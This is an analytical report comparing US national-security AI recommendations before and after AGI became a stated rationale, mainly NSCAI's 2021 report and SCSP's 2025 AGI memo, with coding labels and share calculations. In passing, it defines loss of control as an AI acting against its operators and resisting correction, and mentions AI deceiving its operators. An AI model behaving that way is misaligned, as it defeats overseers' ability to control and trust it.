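# Defense AI reports before and after AGI: which recommendations changed

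## The two groups of reports and how to compare them

Since 2018, commissions, think tanks and congressional panels have published reports advising the US government on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. The reports from 2018 to 2021 dealt mainly with the AI of the time, which did narrow tasks such as recognizing objects in images or predicting when a vehicle would need repair. They treated artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, as remote, or did not discuss it. From 2023 to 2025, some of the same institutions and several new ones published reports that gave the arrival of AGI, or a race with China to reach it, as the main reason for acting.

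Both groups of reports make recommendations on spending, export controls, government offices and security, and many of these look similar. Comparing the groups means identifying which earlier recommendations were renamed, expanded or dropped, and which later ones are new.

### The reports

Three reports make up the earlier group.

- December 2019: the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, assessed how ready the Defense Department was for AI. The department commissioned the study.
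- September 2020: the Future of Defense Task Force, a bipartisan panel of the House Armed Services Committee, reported to that committee.
- March 2021: the commissioners approved the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*, which they addressed to the President and Congress. Congress created the commission (NSCAI) through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, for fiscal year 2019. Its 15 members had already delivered an initial report in July 2019 and interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020.

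The AGI group is larger and more mixed.

- March 2024: Gladstone AI, a small private company, published an action plan on dangerous AI. The State Department commissioned it.
- November 2024: the commissioners voted unanimously for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress set up this commission (USCC) in 2000 and requires a report from it every year.
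- January 2025: a private body that followed NSCAI issued a six-page memo, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025). The project (SCSP) named its addressee in the title of the web version, *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*. No government body commissioned it.
- February 2025 to 2026: RAND published several works on AGI, which it started on its own initiative and paid for partly with philanthropic money. They include a paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, and a review of forecasts by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.
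- March 2025: Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, without a government commission.
- January 2026: two nonprofits turned a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol into a menu of policy options, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). The Future of Life Institute was the partner.

Congress has no AGI report to compare with its 2020 task force report. The closest equivalent is the AGI planning requirement in the defense policy law it passed in 2025.

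Every report in the earlier group came from a government body or had a government client. In the AGI group, only the USCC and Gladstone reports did. Some of the difference in advice may therefore come from who wrote or commissioned the reports.

### What the reports mean by AGI

In a survey of definitions of AGI, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces one early definition to a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. The paper used the term for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "emerging" to "superhuman," and placed ChatGPT at the lowest. Some definitions in the survey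 use economic thresholds instead of abilities, such as $100 billion in profits or 10 percent growth in the world economy.

The national-security reports also define AGI inconsistently. In one sentence, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) described AGI as being as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains and said it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system equal to an ordinary professional in every field might pass the first test but would fail the second. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) adopted DeepMind's levels instead. Its staff expected the next level during 2025 and wrote that only the "virtuoso" levels had yet to arrive, which means that AGI in some form already existed. The USCC's recommended program to acquire AGI therefore concerns a machine nobody had built, while SCSP's recommended cybersecurity standards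 for AGI also cover systems that were then on sale.

RAND's researchers were more explicit about the problem of defining AGI. Sarma and colleagues set out eight existing definitions and settled on systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecast dates depend heavily on the definition. In one survey of AI researchers, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations also varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they used and the warning time they thought they had. Kreps and colleagues gave the contributors to their collection no common definition, but noted afterwards that most had converged on a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at or beyond human level, with some autonomy.

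Some analysts would rather drop the term "AGI." *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, criticizes the term for lacking a clear definition and praises the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 for leaving it out.

The earlier group of reports barely mentions AGI, although the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had a mandate wide enough to cover it. Congress gave the commission a statutory definition of AI that included systems "designed to think or act like a human." NSCAI's members did consider the subject. In their January 2021 draft, they wrote that breakthroughs toward more general AI were "decades away and in no way guaranteed," though they also thought the country should keep working toward them.

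### Five labels for a recommendation

A recommendation has a stated reason, a policy tool, a target, a scale and an addressee. The reason can change while the other parts stay the same. For example, a think tank might advise Congress in 2020 to double a research budget because China is investing in AI, then repeat the proposal in 2025 with the same budget lines because China may reach AGI first.

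A word search would miss this, because it would count the second proposal as AGI policy and the first as something else. It would also overlook plans that never mention AGI but include measures that other reports justify by it. The comparison therefore has to be based on tool, target and scale, with the reason treated separately. Five labels cover the possible outcomes.

- Carried over: the tool, the target and the rough scale are the same. In the January 2021 draft, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the government to protect critical AI intellectual property from theft. In 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project asked for stronger protection against "AGI-related IP theft."
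- Scaled up: the tool and target are the same, with much more money, speed or authority. NSCAI's members wanted federal investment in AI research. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted a program on the model of the Manhattan Project, with multiyear contracting authority and a "DX" rating, the highest priority the Pentagon can give to an order.
- Retargeted: an existing tool applies to a new object. NSCAI's draft included export controls for technology industries critical to national security. SCSP proposed them for source code and training data.
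- New: the earlier reports contain no counterpart. SCSP wanted the National Security Council to prepare options for the President to destroy, disrupt or delay hostile AGI systems. Its footnote for the threats that would call for such options cites NSCAI's 2021 report, so here an old reason supports a new tool.
- Dropped: an earlier recommendation has no counterpart in the later report. In Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection* (2021), the law firm described NSCAI's proposal that the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies assess the risks and impacts of their AI systems. SCSP's memo has nothing like it.

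Some recommendations could fit more than one of these labels. For example, SCSP asked for rules to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. This recommendation could count as new, because the 2021 draft does not single out weights, or as retargeted, because rules for guarding valuable technical secrets are old. The "scaled up" example is similarly debatable, since a program to acquire AGI arguably has a different target from a program of AI research.

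### Two shares, and how easily they move

Two fractions summarize a comparison once every item has a label.

Precedent share = later recommendations with an earlier counterpart ÷ all later recommendations

Retention share = earlier recommendations that reappear later ÷ all earlier recommendations

Items that are carried over, scaled up or retargeted count as having a counterpart. The precedent share is the percentage of later items with a counterpart in the earlier reports, and the retention share is the percentage of earlier items with a counterpart in the later ones. The two can differ widely. For example, if a memo has 15 items and all of them repeat items from a 100-item report, the precedent share is 100 percent and the retention share is 15 percent.

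In an invented example, an earlier report makes ten recommendations. Five of them are about raising research funding, creating a White House technology council, controlling exports of chipmaking tools, screening foreign investment and fighting theft of intellectual property. The other five concern staff: scholarships, a training academy, a reserve corps, visas and courses for officers.

The later report has eight recommendations. It repeats the council and the measures against theft (carried over), asks for ten times the research money (scaled up), and extends export controls to model weights and investment screening to data centers (retargeted). It adds a plan for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it, options for attacking a rival's AGI, and a crisis hotline (all new). It drops all five staff proposals. The precedent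 share is 5/8 and the retention share is 5/10.

Now the same two reports, cut differently:

| How the items are cut | Precedent share | Retention share |
|---|---|---|
| As first listed | 5/8 = 63% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Three new items merged into "prepare for AGI crises" | 5/6 = 83% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Each new item split in two | 5/11 = 45% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Exports, investment and theft merged into "protect technology" in both reports | 3/6 = 50% | 3/8 = 38% |
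| Five staff items merged into "build a workforce" | 5/8 = 63% | 5/6 = 83% |

For the same two reports, the precedent share ranges from 45 to 83 percent and the retention share from 38 to 83 percent. Under a stricter standard of similarity that counts only carried-over items as precedents, the first row's precedent share falls to 2/8, or 25 percent.

Recommendations in real reports can also be counted in more than one way. The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo has three numbered recommendations, or 15 if each bullet under them counts. The USCC's AGI proposal is one recommendation with two specific actions. Following an institution's own numbering leaves less to the reader's judgment, but institutions number their advice in different ways. A percentage therefore means little without the counts behind it, and a difference of ten or twenty percentage points between two pairs of reports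 may reflect only formatting.

Researchers have coded other commissions' recommendations one by one. In *9/11*, a blog essay on her study of intelligence failures, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) followed 340 recommendations from a dozen reports on US intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and 2001. She found that 268 led to no action and 35 were fully implemented, and that 84 percent dealt with the same four problems. Her count is a warning for the AI case because it shows that commissions repeated one another heavily with no new technology to explain it. The *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) tracked the 82 original recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which reported on cyber defense in March 2020.

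No published work appears to compare the earlier defense reports with the AGI reports item by item. The closest work on AI policy is *AI in every home* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which compares the actions in the 2025 AI Action Plan with comments that organizations had sent to the White House. This reference uses its own labels and coding, so another coder could reach different totals from the same texts.

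### What a before-and-after comparison cannot separate

AI advanced between the two groups of reports. NSCAI finished its work more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was in 2020 that AGI would arrive around 2070, and by early 2026 that it would arrive around 2033. Four leading companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025. A recommendation to guard model weights may be new only because far fewer weights were worth stealing in 2021, regardless of what its writers believed about AGI.

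Administrations changed as well, and advisers write for the officials they hope to persuade. In a memo for the incoming Trump team, SCSP contrasted its "moonshots" with the Biden administration's preference for pilot programs. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) that President Trump revoked several of Biden's AI directives in January, then issued a plan with more than 100 of his own in July. A proposal may therefore be missing from a 2025 report because the new officials were unlikely to accept it, even if it was still a good idea.

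Other recommendations disappear because someone carried them out or because their deadline passed. NSCAI's members wrote in 2021 that Congress had already enacted some of their proposals. Ma and Montgomery judged about 80 percent of the Solarium proposals complete or nearly so after four years, which gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reports that NSCAI wanted the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, a goal SCSP could hardly repeat in January 2025. "Dropped" therefore means only that the later report omits a recommendation, whether because of success, failure or a change of mind.

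Differences in length also make omissions harder to interpret. The report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2021) is 756 pages long, including its detailed implementation plans, while SCSP's memo is six, so a low retention share between them is almost inevitable. Length affects the precedent share less, because a long earlier report offers many possible matches, but those extra possibilities probably inflate the share.

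The reports also differ in purpose. The USCC covers the economic and security relationship with China, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, counted only six of the commission's 32 recommendations as focused on competition in emerging technology. The Federation of American Scientists offered a menu of options, which is a weaker commitment than a recommendation. The collection by Kreps and colleagues includes opposing views on whether a faster race to AGI would be safer.

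Comparing an institution with itself, or with its direct successor, removes some of these differences but not all. RAND had the Pentagon as its client in 2019 but chose its own questions in 2025. NSCAI had a mandate from Congress, which its successor, SCSP, did not have.

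## What the National Security Commission on AI recommended in 2021

The report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) has the widest scope of the three earlier reports. It makes proposals on weapons, intelligence, schools, immigration, patents, chip factories and diplomacy, and includes draft legislation and a table of costs. This breadth makes it the best baseline for judging whether a recommendation from 2023 or later is new.

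### Mandate, members and structure

Congress asked for recommendations to "advance the development of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and associated technologies" for national security, according to the contents page of NSCAI's *The Final Report*. This wording presupposes that the country wanted more AI, so the commissioners' job was to work out how to get and use it.

Members of Congress, the secretary of defense and the secretary of commerce chose the 15 commissioners, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Several members held senior posts at companies that sell computing services to the government: Safra Catz at Oracle, Andrew Jassy at Amazon, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google. The commission approved the report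 unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), and submitted it on March 1.

Some members of the commission were later involved in the AGI reports. Schmidt chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Jason Matheny became president of RAND.

The commission did much of its work in public. By its own count, it held five public sessions, with about 15 hours of deliberation, and posted more than 700 pages of draft material for comment. Comparing one of those drafts, from January 2021, with the final report shows what the commissioners changed in the last weeks.

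The final report has two parts of eight chapters each. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era," covers threats, the armed forces, autonomous weapons, intelligence, government staff, testing and civil liberties. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition," covers White House organization, education and immigration, research, patents, chips, technology protection, alliances and related technologies such as quantum computing. The chapters give the main conclusions, and separate "Blueprints for Action" set out the steps for each department. The contents page lists a blueprint for every chapter except the one on autonomous weapons.

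The executive summary groups the recommendations under 15 headings, while the commission's interim report of October 2020 alone contains 66 recommendations. The share of the commission's advice counted as retained therefore depends heavily on which list is used.

### The reasons the commissioners gave

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence starts its executive summary from two convictions. One is that computer systems that do tasks requiring human intelligence, sometimes better than people, will change the world. The other is that AI is making the United States more vulnerable, because China could overtake it as the leading AI power within ten years and because Russia, China and others already use AI to strengthen cyberattacks and disinformation.

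NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) also argued that the government was adopting AI too slowly. It said the government lagged behind business in most kinds of AI, including basic office automation, and that human operators could not defend against drone swarms or AI-enabled cyberattacks without the help of machines. The report acknowledged the risks of moving fast and adopted the basketball coach John Wooden's motto, "be quick, but don't hurry." But it also argued that delay would leave the next generation to face a modern enemy with outdated tools.

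All of these reasons concern AI that existed in 2021 or that the commissioners expected within a few years. The commissioners wrote that the race for AI supremacy was unlike the race to the moon. They saw no single finish line, and described AI as a field of many technologies that would spread through the whole economy.

### Part I: defense, staff and safeguards

The main deadline in Part I is 2025. By then, the commission wanted the Defense Department to have a common digital infrastructure, a workforce with digital skills, and faster purchasing and budgeting. It also wanted "military AI readiness" by that year, which meant new concepts for fighting, a design for a joint warfighting network, more AI research, and systems that could work with those of allies. It told the department to give up weapons ill-equipped for AI-enabled warfare and invest in newer ones. The executive summary includes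 no measure of readiness, and Pentagon leaders were to set the performance goals.

The commissioners considered the shortage of skilled people the greatest obstacle to meeting the deadline. In NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a background chapter of the published report, they listed six elements that AI requires (talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration) and ranked talent first, because people create and manage the other five. They proposed three new institutions:

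- a U.S. Digital Service Academy, to train current and future government employees;
- a civilian National Digital Reserve Corps, to bring in industry experts, academics and recent graduates;
- a Digital Corps, modeled on the Army Medical Corps, to organize the technologists the government already employed.

The commission recommended that intelligence agencies use AI at every stage from collection to analysis and make more use of public information. It also called for a task force and a 24-hour operations center to counter digital disinformation.

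The commission argued that if AI systems fail or behave unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them, Congress will not pay for them and the public will not support them. To build trust in these systems, it recommended research on AI security, a program at the national laboratories on how people and AI work together, more capacity for testing and evaluation, and a senior official for responsible AI in each major agency. It justified these safeguards mainly as a condition for using more AI, and did not suggest slowing AI development anywhere in the executive summary.

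The commission argued that the public would accept AI in intelligence, homeland security and policing only if it could trust the government to respect privacy and civil rights. It called for more public information about how agencies use AI, tools for auditing those uses, stronger oversight, and due process and redress for people whom government AI affects. It also recommended a task force to study new concerns as they arose.

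The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which it considered neither feasible nor in the US interest at the time. It judged that such weapons could comply with the laws of war if designers built and tested them properly and a human commander or operator authorized their use. It made an explicit exception for nuclear weapons, and recommended that the United States publicly affirm its existing policy that only humans can authorize their use and seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

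### Part II: research, chips and technology controls

The first proposal in Part II is a White House Technology Competitiveness Council chaired by the Vice President. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021), the blueprint for the chapter on organization, includes a complete draft of the executive order that would create the council. The draft names 16 members, including the secretaries of state, defense, commerce and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A new assistant to the president would run the staff. The council would write a National Technology Strategy within a year, update it annually, and align departments' budgets with it.

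The council would have had limited power over departments. The draft order barred it from interfering with existing lines of authority and required it to coordinate with the National Security Council on national security. The council would also have had no authority over private companies. The commissioners wanted it to bring security, economic and scientific policy together because they thought no single department could manage all three.

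In its executive summary, the commission recommended that the government double non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026. That implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021 and a roughly 32-fold increase over five years. The commission also proposed creating a National Technology Foundation and tripling the number of National AI Research Institutes. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the commission called a $40 billion investment in AI research a "modest down payment," compared the attitude it wanted to the one behind the interstate highways, and expected federal spending on AI to eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

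Part of the money would go to a National AI Research Infrastructure, with cloud computing, test sites, large open training datasets and an open knowledge network. NSCAI wrote in its January draft that the cost of computing power and data was making it harder for universities and smaller companies to do leading research, so it proposed spreading access widely. It treated open data and shared computing as national strengths, to be combined with stricter protection of a limited set of technologies.

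The commission wanted the United States to lead China in chips by at least two generations and to have several sources of advanced chip manufacturing at home. Its draft report cites a Defense Department estimate that the US share of world chip production would fall to 8 percent by 2022, from 40 percent in the 1990s, and a forecast that Taiwan, China and South Korea would soon make 90 percent of the most advanced chips produced in volume. The commission proposed $35 billion in federal investment and incentives to rebuild domestic manufacturing.

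The United States can reach a two-generation lead by moving faster or by slowing China down, and the commission recommended both. It called for export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies. Companies in the Netherlands and Japan make much of that equipment, so US controls alone would leave China with other suppliers. The commission also recommended stricter screening of foreign investment, more disclosure by investors from competitor nations, and help for universities in protecting their research.

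The commission meant these controls to be narrow. In the draft, it warned that cutting all technology ties with China would hurt US companies and basic research. The blueprint also proposes a regular science and technology dialogue with China, under the State Department, on problems such as climate change and public health.

Part II also includes a second National Defense Education Act with thousands of fellowships, easier visas and green cards for skilled immigrants, patent reform, an Emerging Technology Coalition of democracies, and a Multilateral AI Research Institute. Few of these fit naturally in a short plan about reaching AGI first, so they are likely to be labeled "dropped."

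### What the commission had settled before 2021

NSCAI's 2019 *Interim Report* offered Congress an initial assessment and some interim actions, leaving the full recommendations for the final report. It already identified a major deficit in AI knowledge and skills in the government workforce.

Early in 2020, the commissioners decided to issue recommendations every quarter. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explains that they did so because AI and world politics were moving quickly, and Congress would write that year's defense and budget bills long before March 2021. They also preferred to release each proposal once they were confident in it. Summaries in NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published that October, show which of the best-known proposals came out of this process.

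| Subject | Version in 2020 | Version in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-defense AI research | First quarter: double the funding | Double it every year, to $32 billion in 2026 |
| Computing and data for researchers | First quarter: pilot of a National AI Research Resource; October: test sites and public data sets | National AI Research Infrastructure combining cloud computing, test sites and data |
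| Government staff | Second quarter: Digital Service Academy and reserve corps | Both, along with a Digital Corps |
| White House organization | October: a technology council and a technology adviser | Council under the Vice President, with a draft executive order |

The commission had all four ideas more than four months before its final report, and it expanded two of them considerably in the meantime. A proposal to double research funding once became a proposal to double it every year, and a proposed pilot became a proposal for national infrastructure. The commissioners expanded these proposals without adopting an AGI framing, so a larger number in a later report is weak evidence that AGI was the reason for the increase.

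The 66 recommendations of October 2020 also show how detailed the earlier agenda was. Some are for small sums: $5 million for an Army program to train data scientists, $10 million for the Air Force's online university, and $15 million for an AI partnership between the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Others would change the duties of a single official, for example by making the Pentagon's research chief a co-chair of the body that sets requirements for new weapons.

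### The passage on AGI

The commission discussed AGI in the background chapter, outside the 16 chapters that contain its recommendations. In the January draft, the discussion is one paragraph, headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence." It contrasts AI systems, which had deep but narrow skills, with people, who learn without explicit instruction, apply skills from one task to another and draw on a large store of common sense. It describes AGI as some researchers' name for the goal of getting beyond narrow expertise.

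The commissioners wrote that researchers disagreed about how AI would become more general. Some expected specific breakthroughs to produce humanlike abilities, and others expected gradual progress, one skill at a time. The commissioners did not take a side, but wrote that progress would have to come from several lines of research either way, including new ways of learning, common-sense reasoning and cooperation between people and machines. They expected more general AI to have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security. They called breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed" but said the country should study and work toward such systems anyway.

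The paragraph cites no forecast or survey to support its estimate of "decades," and its only footnote cites two popular articles listing companies that were pursuing AGI. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the commissioners admitted that forecasting AI is difficult. Their example was the recent progress in language models, which few people would have predicted five years earlier, and they cited the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In October 2020, Schmidt and Work had mentioned an AI text generator that wrote as if it were human and said that steady progress in research had become a "step function" in capabilities. The commissioners had therefore noticed the kind of system that later led many forecasters to expect AGI sooner, but they did not connect it to AGI.

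The commission seems to have added a warning about AGI to this passage between January and March 2021. The published chapter keeps the heading and opening sentence from January. But a reader who commented on the full report in 2021 found, on page 36, an acknowledgment that AGI could be dangerous and a call for research on value alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The January paragraph contains neither and describes only benefits and difficulty. The phrase "decades away" is therefore best quoted as the commission's view in January 2021.

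The call for value alignment research is the only proposal that appears to rest on AGI. The executive summary does not use the term, and all of its recommendations would still make sense if AGI were impossible. The chip strategy responds to dependence on foreign factories, the council to scattered responsibility in Washington, and the research budget to competition with China. The draft's encouragement to work toward more general AI came with no budget, office or deadline. The October proposal closest to this is a prize competition for the next wave of AI, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would run. Even that proposal gives teamwork between people and machines as its example of a goal.

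Some recommendations make the most sense if AGI was still far off. A new academy takes years to open and longer to supply experienced officials, so its value depends on the government still needing many human programmers and analysts well into the 2030s. The commissioners did not make this argument, but it could explain why staffing proposals were so prominent in 2021 and why an author who expected AGI within a few years might leave them out.

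### Later concerns that were already present

Several subjects that are prominent in the AGI reports were already on the commission's agenda, usually with a different target.

The commissioners wanted money for AI security research, for example, so that the government's own systems would be robust and reliable. In the draft they called some current systems "narrow and brittle" and worried that AI would behave differently in the field than in a test. An unreliable system like this fails at its task, whereas later writers on loss of control worry about a capable system that pursues the wrong task and resists correction. Testing is a common response to both problems, but a test of whether software recognizes a tank in bad weather is little evidence of whether an AI system would deceive its operators. A later call for safety testing can therefore count as a retargeted recommendation if reports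 are compared by the tools they recommend, or as a new one if they are compared by the dangers they address.

The overlap is greater for talks on crisis stability, where a later proposal for US-China talks on AGI would change only the subject. The commissioners feared that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation, so they recommended a Strategic Security Dialogue with China. The blueprint makes it the main forum for discussing how each side tests and uses AI-enabled weapons, and suggests that the two governments might agree on practical measures to build confidence. The commissioners kept it separate from the science dialogue so that disputes over trade or research would not interrupt it. They acknowledged that China had resisted such talks for nearly a decade.

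In the executive summary, the commissioners also wrote that biosecurity "must become a top-tier priority in national security policy." They were writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they listed biological data among the information that adversaries were collecting on Americans. In October 2020, three groups that study risks from advanced AI had praised the commission's papers on pandemic response and urged it to include the subject in its main work and final report, in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute (2020). The commission was already interested in pandemics, so the comment may not have changed much, but it shows that groups now associated with warnings about AGI were lobbying the commission on a more conventional subject.

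The commission also recommended protections against theft, though in the executive summary these apply mainly to universities and research institutions. They include better cybersecurity, sharing information about specific threats, and closer vetting of visas for some research collaborations. The commission did not single out the security of AI companies, which now hold the most valuable models.

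The executive summary has no clear precedent for rules on AI developers. None of its recommendations would have required a company to test a model before release, report a dangerous capability or stop a training run. The commissioners saw companies mainly as sources of technology and talent that the government needed to attract. They wrote in the draft that most AI progress should remain with the private sector and universities, but that the government should pay for the large investments that even big technology companies could not be expected to make.

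## The commission's successor turns to AGI: the 2025 presidential memo

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) ended its work in October 2021. That month its chair, Eric Schmidt, and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, founded a private nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to build on that work. Because largely the same people gave advice before and after AGI became a reason to act, SCSP's January 2025 AGI memo is the closest available test of how that reason changed their advice.

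In SCSP's *Cover Letter from the CEO*, which introduces a roadmap for the incoming Trump administration, Bajraktari presented NSCAI and SCSP as one effort going back to 2018. But NSCAI's members voted on their report and posted drafts for comment, while SCSP wrote the AGI memo for Trump's transition team and put no names on it.

### The case for a national AGI program

SCSP was writing about a race to AGI before the 2024 election, so the change of administration does not explain its interest in AGI, although it may have influenced the memo's style. SCSP's strategy report of May 2024, *Vision for Competitiveness*, called for winning such a race. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the report came out a month before "Situational Awareness," Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read essay on AGI, and treats it as a sign that mainstream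 Washington was already moving in the same direction. In September 2024, Bajraktari published an article in *Foreign Policy* about a coming AGI presidency.

The memo compares the United States and China on current AI technology, national ambition and infrastructure. On technology, SCSP put the United States ahead for the time being. Private AI investment there in 2023 was almost nine times China's, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that reportedly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o. On infrastructure, American companies led in chips and cloud computing, while China generated about twice as much electricity.

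SCSP based its argument for a government program mainly on China's ambitions. It named two Chinese institutes that openly aim at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and cited their websites as evidence of their goals. The United States, it observed, had no national program with that name. SCSP also pointed to Xi Jinping's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, citing a 2017 Chinese government plan. That plan was four years old when NSCAI reported, and the aim concerns AI in general, so the commissioners could have made this part of the case for AGI too.

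SCSP had less to support its timing. It expected the next level of AGI during 2025, and its footnote cites Bajraktari's own article and a blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which was selling the technology. SCSP's *Defense Transition* (2025), a companion memo from the same month, cites the same two pieces as "recent trend data" for a looser forecast that the next levels would arrive during Trump's term. Neither memo develops its own forecast.

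### The fifteen recommendations

The table sets each of the memo's 15 bulleted recommendations beside its closest counterpart in NSCAI's work.

| SCSP's recommendation | Closest NSCAI recommendation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, under a general | None; its computing proposals were for researchers and for ordinary defense work | New |
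| 2. Six-month steering committee of technologists, reporting to the President | None; its White House council was permanent | New |
| 3. Small team of technology strategists under the Vice President | Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the Vice President | Carried over |
| 4. Funding for Manhattan-style programs and for AI in civilian agencies | More money for non-defense AI research | Retargeted |
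| 5. National infrastructure bank for AGI projects | None; its incentives for chip factories come closest | New |
| 6. Options for attacking hostile AGI systems | None | New |
| 7. Counter-proliferation playbook for AGI | Controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies | Retargeted |
| 8. International cooperation on AGI security | Coalition of democracies and a multilateral research institute | Retargeted |
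| 9. Export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data | Export controls on chipmaking equipment | Retargeted |
| 10. Stronger protection against theft of intellectual property | The same, for critical AI technology | Carried over |
| 11. Research security in AGI labs and universities | The same, mainly for universities and research institutions | Carried over |
| 12. Mandatory cybersecurity standards for AGI | Better cybersecurity at research institutions | Retargeted |
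| 13. A position on open-source models | None | New |
| 14. Rules for protecting model weights | Protection of AI intellectual property, without singling out weights | Retargeted |
| 15. Clear roles for government and companies ("the nationalization issue") | None | New |

The precedent share is 3/15 (20 percent) if only carried-over items count, and 9/15 (60 percent) if retargeted items count too.

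Several labels are open to dispute. The team under the Vice President is much smaller than the 16-member council NSCAI designed. A coder who required similar scale would reject the match, lowering the strict share to 2/15, or 13 percent. Items 12 and 14 would put legal duties on companies, whereas NSCAI mostly offered help to universities. Counting duties and help as different tools would lower the lenient share to 7/15, or 47 percent. A more generous coder could match the cluster with NSCAI's computing proposals and the bank with NSCAI's chip incentives, raising the lenient share to 11/15, or 73 percent.

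Seven of the nine bullets in the defensive part of the memo have precedents, but only two of the five on organization and money do. The programs that give the memo its theme are not in the count, because SCSP described them in the paragraph above the bullets. Adding them as a sixteenth item, with no precedent, would lower the lenient share to 9/16, or 56 percent.

None of the items counts as scaled up, which is surprising for a memo that invokes the Manhattan Project. The proposals may be more ambitious than those of 2021, but SCSP, unlike NSCAI, attached no sum of money to them, so there is no figure to compare. SCSP called its strategy "conservative" and "affordable," and suggested that a bank offering loans, guarantees and equity could draw in private capital and spare the federal budget.

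Two of the six new items are closer to questions than to recommendations. SCSP asked for a simple position on limiting harm from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, but did not propose one. On nationalization, it asked the government to clarify who does what, but did not say whether the state should own or direct AGI development. NSCAI's draft had said that most AI progress should stay with companies and universities.

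The counter-proliferation item is more concrete. SCSP wanted officials to identify the points at which the United States controls what a developer of advanced AGI needs, and then to make stopping the spread of AGI the job of the agencies that already do this for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They would use export controls, denial of technology and cooperation with other countries. This approach suits chipmaking machines, which have to be shipped from one of a few suppliers, better than code or training data, which a thief can copy. For code and data, the controls in item 9 depend heavily on the security measures in items 10 to 12 and 14.

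### Several moonshots at once

NSCAI's commissioners wrote in 2021 that the AI competition was unlike the race to the moon because AI was a field of many technologies, not a single breakthrough. The memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) also contrasts AGI with the space race, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It says AGI is "not a pure hardware game," so the government can afford several moonshots in parallel, which makes it more likely that one will succeed. SCSP's *AGI with PJ Maykish*, a podcast episode about the memo, compares these moonshots to Apollo, the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed, which developed COVID-19 vaccines.

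Whether a moonshot makes sense depends on what kind of thing AGI is, and SCSP described it in two different ways in the same month. In the AGI memo, SCSP described it as a general purpose technology that arrives in levels and spreads through the economy, as electricity did. A crash program to develop such a technology has no obvious point at which it has succeeded. In the defense memo, SCSP called AGI a "technological milestone" that the United States must reach first, which suits a moonshot much better because it gives the program a clear endpoint.

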